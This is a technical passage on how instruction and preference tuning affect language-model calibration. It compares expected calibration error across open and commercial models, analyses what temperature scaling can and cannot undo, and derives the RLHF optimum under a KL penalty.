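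The questions required short written answers and had no lettered options. They included 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling. To calculate the ECE after scaling, the researchers fitted a temperature on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this for each fifth.

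| Model | TriviaQA, before → after | SciQ, before → after | TruthfulQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.079 | 0.216 → 0.149 | 0.432 → 0.304 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.409 → 0.368 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 |

The two Claude models had about the same error as GPT-4. All four models did far worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, than on ordinary trivia. The error depended much more on the questions than on the model.

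Rescaling helped only a little, perhaps partly because of the sampling method. If all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is exactly 1, and raising 1 to any power still gives 1, so no temperature can correct it unless the estimate is smoothed first. A model whose true confidence in an answer is 0.9 would still give that answer in all ten samples about 35% of the time. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5 and saw no meaningful improvement, but 20 samples are still too few to distinguish 0.97 from 1.

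Different sampling settings also make the comparison between companies less reliable. The researchers kept each provider's defaults, so GPT-4 and Llama 2 sampled from all tokens, while Claude used a top-p of 0.7. With that setting, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If one token has a probability of 0.75 of starting the answer, every sampled answer will start with it. The Claude figures may therefore overstate how confident the underlying model was.

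Tian and colleagues did not test a pretrained Claude, so their results show that the released models were overconfident but not that tuning caused this. Kadavath and colleagues had compared a pretrained Anthropic model with an RLHF version in 2022, but those were research models. Tian and colleagues compared pretrained and chat versions of only one model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and found that RLHF generally worsened its calibration.

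Their main finding concerned probabilities that a model writes out. When GPT-4 stated a probability along with its answer, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.024, compared with 0.078 when the researchers sampled its answers. On SciQ, stating a probability reduced the error only slightly, from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.056. Claude 1's error on SciQ was higher when it stated one guess and its probability (0.265) than when the researchers sampled its answers (0.216). A tuned model can therefore have information about its uncertainty that its answer probabilities do not reflect, though models differ in how well they can state it.

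### Six pairs of open models

Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can download the pretrained and tuned versions and read their logits. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama and Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned counterparts, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Averaged over seven tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its pretrained version. In the larger models, the accuracy gap between the versions shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

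The pretrained models needed solved examples in the prompt to be well calibrated. Without these, the models were underconfident when the options were labelled with plain letters, because they put little probability on any of the letters and often favoured starting the response another way. Solved examples fixed this but made little difference to the tuned models, which were overconfident either way. The calibration gap between the two versions therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a comparison without solved examples can understate it.

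*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that another 2023 analysis, by Zhu and colleagues, identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. The 2026 study extends the comparison to newer models, covering a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, whereas Xiao and colleagues picked models for their poor calibration.

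Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each pair on MMLU in three set-ups, all without solved examples: the pretrained model with a plain text prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with the question in its chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives the ECE for each set-up, with the tuned model's error rate for comparison.

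| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Share of wrong answers, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

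Tuning raised the ECE in all six pairs, by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template, so the increase in ECE did not come from the models getting more questions wrong.

The increase in ECE varied widely between models. From the pretrained model to the tuned one with its template, ECE rose by 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Excluding Gemma 3 4B lowers the average total increase from 15.8 points to 11.8.

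Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they computed the ECE and the Brier score from the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did, but their published values fit a calculation from the top answer alone much better. If Gemma 3 4B had put all of its probability on one option for every question, its 58% accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over the top answers. The paper reports 0.416, and no set of probabilities with 58% accuracy could score above 0.36 over all four options. It seems safest to read the table as giving the ECE of the top answers and not to compare it with GPT-4's 0.074, which would roughly double if calculated the same way.

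The last column of the table helps explain the differences between models. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 is overconfident by exactly its error rate, so the error rate sets a rough ceiling on the ECE. Both tuned Gemma models are close to that ceiling, so they gave nearly all their answers a probability near 1. The larger one has the lower ECE because it makes fewer mistakes, not because it is less confident. The two Llama models are at about half their ceiling, and the two Qwen models are at 80% to 90% of theirs. How close a model is to its ceiling depends much more on its family than on its size.

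The test also appears to have been small. Fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracies match multiples of 1/285 to two decimal places, which suggests 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions split into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.05. Five of the six pretrained models are therefore hard to distinguish from a perfectly calibrated one, and only Gemma 3 27B is clearly miscalibrated. The increases in ECE for the Qwen and Gemma models are far too large to be due to chance, but the increase for Llama 3.1 70B is less certain.

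### What the chat template adds

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of miscalibration and that the template makes it worse. The averages support this, but they depend heavily on Qwen and Gemma. Tuning added 5.1 points of error for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, while the template added 4.9 and 2.9. Someone who tested the tuned Llama models only with the template would therefore attribute all of the added error to tuning, when about half came from the template.

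The two prompts also differ in their wording. The plain one introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat version instructs the model to answer the question. The 2.7-point difference therefore includes the effects of both the template and the wording. On a test of 285 questions, a difference this small could easily be noise for any one model, but the ECE rose in all six.

The template's effect does not carry over reliably to P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) separately for each of a question's four options and this time included all four in the calculation, so a quarter of the proposed answers are right.

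| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 |

Tuning again raised the ECE in every pair, but the template then lowered it in three of the six. The change in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.021 to 0.655, is the largest in the study. Three out of four proposed answers are wrong, so a model that answered "true" to all of them with complete certainty would have an ECE of 0.75. An average P(True) of about 0.90 would produce an ECE of 0.655.

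The pretrained Gemma 3 4B was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.021, but its P(True) contained almost no information about which answers were right. Its Brier score on this test was 0.188, and a model that gave every option a probability of 25% would score 0.1875. Tuning therefore had little useful signal to destroy. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B is a better example of what tuning can damage, because its ECE (0.027) and Brier score (0.099) were both low.

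Pretrained models were not always calibrated on P(True), either. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.191 before tuning, and the two Qwen models were above 0.13. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found in 2022 that P(True) was poorly calibrated until the prompt included solved examples. The prompts in the newer study had none.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage or to choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". These stated confidences were mostly worse calibrated than P(True). For Llama 3.1 70B with the chat template, the ECE was 0.414 for percentages and 0.451 for phrases, compared with 0.113 for P(True). Tian and colleagues had found that stated probabilities were often better calibrated than token probabilities, but they asked only about the model's chosen answer, whereas this test also includes the three wrong options for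 every question. A model that states high confidence in every answer it sees can do well when asked only about its chosen answers, if they are usually right, but it will do badly when the wrong options are included.

### Answers that appear as the model's own

With a chat template, a proposed answer can appear in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two placements for the same questions and answers, and found that the tuned models assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. They call this "ownership bias". The table gives the average increase in confidence across the six models, in percentage points.

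| Measure of confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 |

The extra confidence applied to both right and wrong answers. Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

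The size of the effect varied by model. For P(True), moving the answer into the assistant's turn raised ECE by 25 points for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B. The effect had the same direction on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, the ECE of P(True) was also higher, by 7.7 points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

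Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer in the assistant's turn as one they must already have been confident in, since otherwise they would have given a different one. They also note that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect and made the models more confident in the user's answers. However, the models had not chosen most of the answers in the assistant's turn, because the researchers placed all four options there one after another. At least for the stated percentages, the question also changed from how sure the model was about "the answer" to how sure it was about "your answer", so either the answer's position or the word "your" could have raised the confidence.

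It is therefore better to put the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. Subtracting the differences from the template column above gives an estimate of the resulting ECE for P(True), assuming that the column's figures come from answers in the assistant's turn. The estimate is 0.161 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B, both slightly lower than for the pretrained versions, but still 0.403 for Gemma 3 4B.

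Ownership bias accounts for only part of the loss of calibration, because tuned models are overconfident even when they receive a plain prompt with no turns. The experiment also does not show that preference tuning created the bias, since it tested only tuned models.

### Several training stages in one comparison

These comparisons are all between a pretrained model and a finished product. After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning and then some form of preference training, often with further steps. OpenAI says GPT-4's RLHF included an additional reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The increase from 0.007 to 0.074 and the 13.1 points in the newer study are each the combined result of everything done after pretraining.

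There is direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning contributes to worse calibration. He et al. tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Llama from successive stages of tuning. Confidence on MMLU rose at every stage, including the supervised one, whether or not accuracy improved. The difference in ECE between the pretrained and final models would therefore overstate the effect of preference training.

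A smaller experiment shows how supervised training alone can cause overconfidence. He et al. fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama to judge whether two questions were duplicates, answering "(A)" or "(B)". They trained one version only on the opening bracket, a second only on the letter, and a third on both. When tested on MMLU, the version trained on the bracket answered in the right format, and its calibration stayed close to that of the pretrained model given solved examples in its prompt. The other two versions were overconfident.

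None of the three had preference training. They minimised log loss, but only on questions about duplicates. The confidence that suited those questions carried over to exam questions, on which the model was less often right. The argument that log loss produces calibration applies to data like the training data, so training on a narrow set of examples does little to ensure calibration on other data.

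Measuring the effect of preference tuning alone requires comparing the models from just before and just after that stage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* includes both models for a Mistral-7B lineage, in which calibration error appeared mainly after DPO. OpenAI's plots and the six open pairs include no intermediate model, so they cannot show whether the same is true of GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3.

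## What it would mean for tuning only to sharpen the probabilities

Tuned models may be overconfident because tuning keeps the pretrained model's ranking of answers and only makes its probabilities more extreme. If so, dividing the logits by a single number, the temperature, would undo the change. But a temperature can also make a tuned model calibrated again without restoring the pretrained model's probabilities, so a test that shows only restored calibration doesn't show that tuning only sharpened the probabilities.

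### Exact sharpening

Suppose that a pretrained model gives the options of a question the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ Tuning has sharpened the model exactly if the tuned probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,k}}, \qquad k > 1,$$

with the same $k$ for every question. The table works through one question with $k = 2.5$.

| Option | Pretrained probability | Raised to the power 2.5 | Tuned probability | Tuned probability at temperature 2.5 |
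|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1768 | 0.751 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0493 | 0.209 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0087 | 0.037 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

A temperature of 2.5 raises each tuned probability to the power 1/2.5 and renormalises. That cancels the sharpening and gives back the original numbers.

Sharpening acts on the ratios between options. The pretrained model makes B six times as likely as D, and the tuned model makes it 88 times as likely, which is 6 to the power 2.5. On a logarithmic scale the relation is a straight line:

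$$\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = k\,\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

Anyone with both versions of a model can test this by plotting the tuned log-ratio against the pretrained one for every pair of options on every question. If the sharpening is exact, all the points lie on the same line through the origin, with slope $k$.

This test has to compare the probabilities of the other answers as well as the top one. A tuned model with the probabilities (0.75, 0.10, 0.09, 0.06) would have the same first choice as the one in the table and almost the same confidence. But its ratio of A to B would imply a power of 3.9 and its ratio of B to D a power of 0.3, so no single temperature would turn its probabilities back into (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05).

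Sharpening is also the smallest change that makes a distribution more certain. Mattei and Loureiro make this precise by fixing a level of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and finding the distribution at that level that is closest to the original. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. If the original has a single top option, the closest distribution is always the original rescaled by some temperature.

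The power of 2.5 comes from an experiment by Kadavath and colleagues that made the idea popular. They found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model on three evaluations. They connected this with an earlier result from Anthropic, in which RLHF models had gender-bias scores very similar to those of a pretrained model at a lower temperature. Sharpening could produce such a result because it magnifies existing preferences. At a power of 2.5, a 60:40 preference for one pronoun becomes 73:27. However, a bias score is a single summary number, so very different sets of probabilities can produce the same score. Kadavath and colleagues called the work "a quick experiment" and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

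### Four claims about temperature

"Tuning only sharpens the model" can mean at least four things, and different observations would refute them.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| One temperature recovers the pretrained distribution | The two versions rank the options of a question differently, or the ratios between options do not follow a single power |
| One temperature restores calibration on every task | A temperature that calibrates the model on one task leaves it clearly miscalibrated on another |
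| A temperature that varies by task or question restores calibration | The model is still miscalibrated on new questions after someone fits a temperature to similar ones |
| Confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones | Right answers get no more confidence than wrong ones, so that AUROC is near 0.5 |

Each claim is weaker than the one before, but the earlier claims do not always imply the later ones. Recovering the pretrained distribution restores calibration only on tasks where the pretrained model was calibrated. Suppose it was calibrated on trivia but needed a temperature of 1.5 on law questions. If tuning then raised every probability to the power of 2.5 and renormalized, the tuned model would need a temperature of 2.5 on trivia and 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 on law. No single temperature would calibrate it on both, even though tuning had only sharpened the probabilities. It is therefore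 useful to fit two temperatures for each task, one that best matches the right answers and one that best matches the pretrained model's probabilities.

Fitting a temperature successfully on one task is weak evidence that tuning only sharpened the probabilities. The usual method picks the temperature with the lowest log loss on held-out questions. Mattei and Loureiro show that at this temperature, the model's average log loss equals the loss expected under its own probabilities. One adjustable number can nearly always satisfy that single condition. Using the same temperature on ten different tasks is a much harder test, because the condition has to hold on every task.

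Even on one task, a single temperature can fail to correct a model's calibration. For example, a model might answer two-option questions with a confidence of 0.95 on half of them and 0.75 on the other half, and be right 70% of the time in both halves. Its ECE would be 0.15. The more confident half needs a temperature of about 3.5 and the other half about 1.3, so no single temperature can calibrate both, and the lowest ECE that one can reach is about 0.06.

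Letting the temperature vary from question to question removes this obstacle, but it can also make the claim untestable. As long as a question has a single top option, adjusting the temperature can give that option any confidence between an even split and 1. Someone could therefore set every confidence to the model's overall accuracy and get an ECE of zero, whatever tuning had done to the model. The claim is testable only if the temperatures are chosen without looking at the correct answers.

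*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) compares a model's distribution of answers with the true distribution for each question. The mean distance was 0.22 without temperature scaling, 0.17 with one temperature for all questions and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each. But choosing the separate temperatures required knowing the true distribution for every question, which the paper calls "an unreasonable assumption".

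A second network could instead predict a suitable temperature from the question, and Mattei and Loureiro list several such methods. If one worked, it would not show that the tuned model's own probabilities still contained information about which questions it tends to get wrong, because the second network could have learned this itself.

### What a temperature cannot change

A temperature never changes the order of the options within a question, so it cannot undo a change in that order caused by tuning. Suppose the pretrained model gives A 0.30 and B 0.50, and tuning adds 1 to the logit of A on every question, perhaps because of a bias toward that letter. The tuned model then gives A 0.54 and B 0.33. A stays ahead at every temperature, but subtracting 1 from its logit would restore the original probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear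 in the logits that never changes a model's top choice. A linear correction that can remove a letter bias must therefore be able to change some of the model's answers.

Sharpening alone can raise the average probability of A, so a higher average isn't enough to show a bias toward A. If a pretrained model gives A 0.40 and the other three letters 0.20 each on every question, sharpening by 2.5 raises A's average from 0.40 to 0.65. The log-ratio plot would distinguish the two cases, because a letter bias shifts the line away from the origin and sharpening makes it steeper.

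A distribution over four options can vary in three independent ways, and temperature controls only one of them. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured how closely the outputs of twelve models fitted a target distribution. Even when the best temperature for each prompt was picked after the fact, ten of the models fitted the target worse than both of their fine-tuned versions.

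The limit is clearest on disagreement questions, where the pretrained and tuned models rank different options first. Suppose the pretrained model gives two options probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The tuned model will put at least half its probability on the first option at any temperature. The closest it can come to the pretrained model is an even split, which it approaches as the temperature goes to infinity.

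Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, ran into this problem when they fitted temperatures by minimising the KL divergence from the pretrained distribution to the tuned one. Questions on which the two models disagreed pushed the temperature so high that the tuned models became underconfident, so the method leaves these questions out. The paper also states, as a general rule, that the best temperature is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the tuned model's top option less than an equal share of the probability. This is true for two options but not always for four. If the pretrained probabilities are (0.20, 0.70, 0.05, 0.05) and the tuned ones are (0.68, 0.25, 0.035, 0.035), the best temperature is about 2.2, because both models give the last two options low probabilities.

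A later paper, *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), proves the correct condition, which is that a finite temperature is best exactly when the tuned logits, taken over all the questions in the fit, have a higher average under the pretrained probabilities than under equal weights. The two versions of the model can therefore disagree even when the best temperature is finite. In the example with four options, the tuned model's top option still differs from the pretrained model's, however well the temperature is chosen.

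Between questions, a temperature can change the order of the confidences. At power $k$, the confidence in the top option is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} (p_j/p_1)^k},$$

where option 1 is the top one. With two options, the sum has a single term, which always shrinks as $p_1$ grows. The question with the higher confidence therefore keeps it at every temperature. With three or more options, the result also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided. Take one question with the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another with (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). The first has the higher confidence, but cubing the probabilities and renormalising gives 0.52 for the first and 0.69 for the second. The close rival at 0.49 holds back the first question, while cubing leaves the two weaker rivals in the second far behind.

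An example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows how far a change in temperature can move one input in a ranking by confidence. An image classifier has a confidence of 0.45 in its answer for image A, 0.40 for image B and 0.38 for image C. For image B, it gives each of the other three classes a probability of 0.20. Image B has the highest confidence of the three at a temperature of 0.3 and the lowest at a temperature of 3.

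This makes AUROC harder to use as a test. On multiple-choice questions, a sharpened model can have a different AUROC from its pretrained version even though both contain the same information. A fair comparison would first rescale the tuned model's probabilities by the temperature that best matches them to the pretrained model's. P(True) doesn't have this problem because it has only two options, so changing the temperature can't change its AUROC.

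In practice, the reordering seems to make little difference. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied models that decline to answer when their confidence is low, and measured how far they fell short of a model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In their main tests, on image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but hardly reduced this shortfall. Temperature scaling is therefore unlikely to fix a model whose confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

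All of this applies to one-token answers. With longer answers, applying a temperature at each token can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 40% of the time, and otherwise begins with "It" and chooses evenly between two continuations. "Paris" is the most likely answer, at 0.40 against 0.30 for each of the others. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalizing raises "Paris" to 0.47. But doing the same at each token raises "It" from 0.60 to 0.69, which leaves "Paris" with 0.31 and each of the other answers with 0.35. Lettered questions have one-token answers, so they are a cleaner test of sharpening.

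### From a restored ECE to an intact predictor

A common argument runs from a successful temperature to the conclusion that tuning left the underlying predictor intact. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The pretrained model is calibrated on some set of questions.
2. The tuned model is overconfident on the same questions.
3. One temperature makes the tuned model calibrated again.
4. If a temperature can repair a model's overconfidence, sharpening must have caused it.

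The first three are matters of measurement. The last usually goes unstated, and it is false.

A pretrained model might answer 100 two-option questions, each with a confidence of 0.80, and get 80 right. Tuning then changes 30 of its answers, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, and raises its confidence to 0.95 on every question. It still gets 80 right, and a temperature of 2.1 brings its confidence back to 0.80 and its ECE to zero. The tuned model then matches the pretrained one in accuracy, confidence and calibration, even though it answers 30 of the 100 questions differently.

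Tuning can also leave a model's answers unchanged but alter its confidence so that it no longer indicates which answers are doubtful. Suppose a pretrained model answers 50 questions with a confidence of 0.90 and gets 45 right, then answers 50 more with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 30 right. Tuning then raises every confidence to 0.97 without changing any of the answers.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
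|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 75% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Tuned | 75% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| Tuned, at temperature 3.2 | 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |

The temperature removes all of the calibration error, but every answer now has a confidence of 0.75, so confidence no longer distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. This loss makes the Brier score higher than it was before tuning, but it doesn't affect the ECE, which doesn't measure discrimination.

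A forecaster can lower its ECE by discarding information. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event gets an ECE of at least one third on a finite sample, while one who always says 0.5 gets close to zero. The example is extreme, but it shows that a tuned model with a lower ECE after scaling than its pretrained version is not necessarily the better predictor.

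Something similar to the first invented case happens in real models. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature to the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. This cut its ECE on MMLU from 10.8% to 1.5%, even though the tuned model disagreed with its pretrained version on some of the questions. The Brier score fell much less, from 0.461 to 0.441, because most of it came from errors that no temperature affects. The researchers also compared the predictions the two versions would make from each layer. Where the versions agreed on the answer, these predictions differed little and the tuned version mainly ended up more confident, as expected if tuning only sharpens the probabilities. Where the versions disagreed, the predictions diverged abruptly at an intermediate layer. The single fitted temperature restored calibration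 on average over both kinds of question.

The argument does not work in reverse either. If no temperature calibrates a tuned model, the pretrained model may have been miscalibrated, as in the law-question example, or the tuned model may have become better at answering.

### When tuning improves the answers

Sharpening keeps the top option on every question, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. Any change in accuracy, even an improvement, therefore rules out exact sharpening. Tuning raised the average accuracy across the six pairs of open models described earlier, so the tuned models cannot all be sharpened copies of their pretrained versions, although it is hard to call a change damage when it increases accuracy.

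If tuning has made a model more accurate, the pretrained model's confidence is also the wrong target. Suppose the two versions disagree on 30% of questions, and the tuned version is right on 60% of these and the pretrained version on 40%. The tuned version is then 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percentage points more accurate overall. If its confidence matched that of a perfectly calibrated pretrained model, it would be 6 points too low on average. Luo and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning to explain why matching the two distributions makes tuned models underconfident.

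Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the model is for. Hubinger and colleagues want to use a pretrained model to predict the world, so any departure from the pretrained distribution needs explaining, even one that raises an exam score. Someone who only wants to know how much to trust an answer has no reason to prefer the pretrained distribution.

Changed answers also differ in how much they reveal. If the pretrained model gives two options 0.36 and 0.35, a tiny shift can swap them, and a model that swapped only such pairs would still be close to a sharpened copy. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.05, a swap means tuning has overturned a firm preference. *SupportCal* measures this by dividing the pretrained probability of the tuned model's answer by that of the pretrained model's own first choice, which gives 0.97 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Luo, Lin and colleagues caution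 that the ratio can also be high because the pretrained model is very uncertain and spreads its probability thinly over all the options. They therefore check whether other pretrained models support the tuned model's answer too. The median disagreement rate on one medical benchmark is 28.9%, so how far the tuned models have moved depends heavily on how many of those disagreements are near-ties.

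## Why preference training raises confidence

RLHF maximises a reward instead of minimising log loss, but that alone doesn't explain why tuned models usually err towards overconfidence. Part of the explanation is which probabilities the RLHF objective favours, and that depends on how the reward relates to the probabilities the model started with.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi_i$ that maximise

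$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{p_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability under the reference model, the model from which this stage of training starts. The reference is usually the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not the pretrained model. The second sum is the KL divergence between the new model and the reference, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for it.

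Since $r_i = \beta \log e^{r_i/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}.$$

Dividing $p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}$ by its total $Z$ over all responses gives a probability distribution $\pi^*$. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Training can't change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is

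$$\pi^*_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give this proof and credit the formula to the paper that introduced DPO. The effect on any two responses is easier to see on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j} = \log\frac{p_i}{p_j} + \frac{r_i - r_j}{\beta}.$$

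Training adds the difference in reward between two responses, divided by $\beta$, to the existing log-ratio of their probabilities. If both earn the same reward, their ratio stays the same, so the KL penalty doesn't sharpen the distribution by itself. A reward that favoured unlikely responses would flatten it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that whether the optimum is more concentrated than the distribution of human responses depends on the reward, the reference and the target.

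### A reward that follows the reference probabilities

Exact sharpening multiplies every log-ratio by the same power $k$. For the optimum to do this, the reward has to satisfy

$$r_i - r_j = \beta\,(k-1)\,\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

for every pair of options. The reward must therefore rise linearly with the log of the reference probability, $r_i = c\,\log p_i + d$. The constant $d$ can differ from question to question because it cancels, but $c$ and $\beta$ have to be the same throughout. The optimum is then

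$$\pi^*_i \propto p_i^{\,1 + c/\beta},$$

and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ recovers the reference model. The temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues found for their RLHF model would correspond to $c = 1.5\beta$.

There is some reason to expect a positive $c$. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, and that a reward model trained on their judgements learns to reward it. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Within each pair, the response to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated coefficient was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

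These estimates can't directly replace $c$ in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to log-likelihoods per token, while the KL penalty applies to the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 per token is about 0.003 on the total log-likelihood. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gives a power of 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. The per-token and total log-likelihoods are equal for a single-letter answer, which has one token, but the annotators rated long responses.

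The theory also predicts pure sharpening only among responses of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on tasks such as joke writing, where many responses are equally good. A four-option multiple-choice question has one right answer, and a reward model that scored correctness would add a separate bonus for it. The power law would then hold for the probability ratios among the three wrong options, but not for ratios involving the right one.

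### A reward for correct answers

Rewarding correct answers can also sharpen a model's probabilities. In a hypothetical example, a right answer earns a reward of $a$, a wrong one earns nothing, and $a/\beta = 5$. The reference model gives four options the probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). If the second option is right and the model memorises this during training, the optimal policy gives that option a probability of 98%.

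On a new question, the model has no memorised answer to draw on. Assume that the reference model is calibrated for every option and that its probabilities contain everything it can tell about the answer. Among all questions with these four probabilities, the first option is right half the time, so choosing it earns $0.50a$ on average. The expected reward for option $i$ is $a\,p_i$, and the optimum becomes

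$$\pi^*_i \propto p_i\,e^{a p_i/\beta}.$$

| Option | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Tuned probability at temperature 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.779 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.172 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The tuned model now assigns 78% probability to option A, which is right only half the time. Training favors this overconfidence because a reward for correct answers is not a proper scoring rule. Choosing options in proportion to their true probabilities earns $0.365a$ on average, while always choosing A earns $0.50a$. Only the KL penalty stops the model from putting all its probability on A.

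This distribution is sharper than the reference distribution, but no single temperature undoes the change. The ratio of A to B equals the reference ratio raised to the power of 3.0, while the power is 2.1 for B to C and 1.5 for C to D. A temperature of 2.46 restores A to 0.50 but leaves D at 0.08 instead of 0.05. The temperature that restores the top option also varies between questions, from about 2.3 when the reference probabilities are (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) to 1.9 when they are (0.48, 0.47, 0.03, 0.02).

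These differences are small enough for a calibration test to miss, but they would be visible in a plot of tuned against reference log-ratios.

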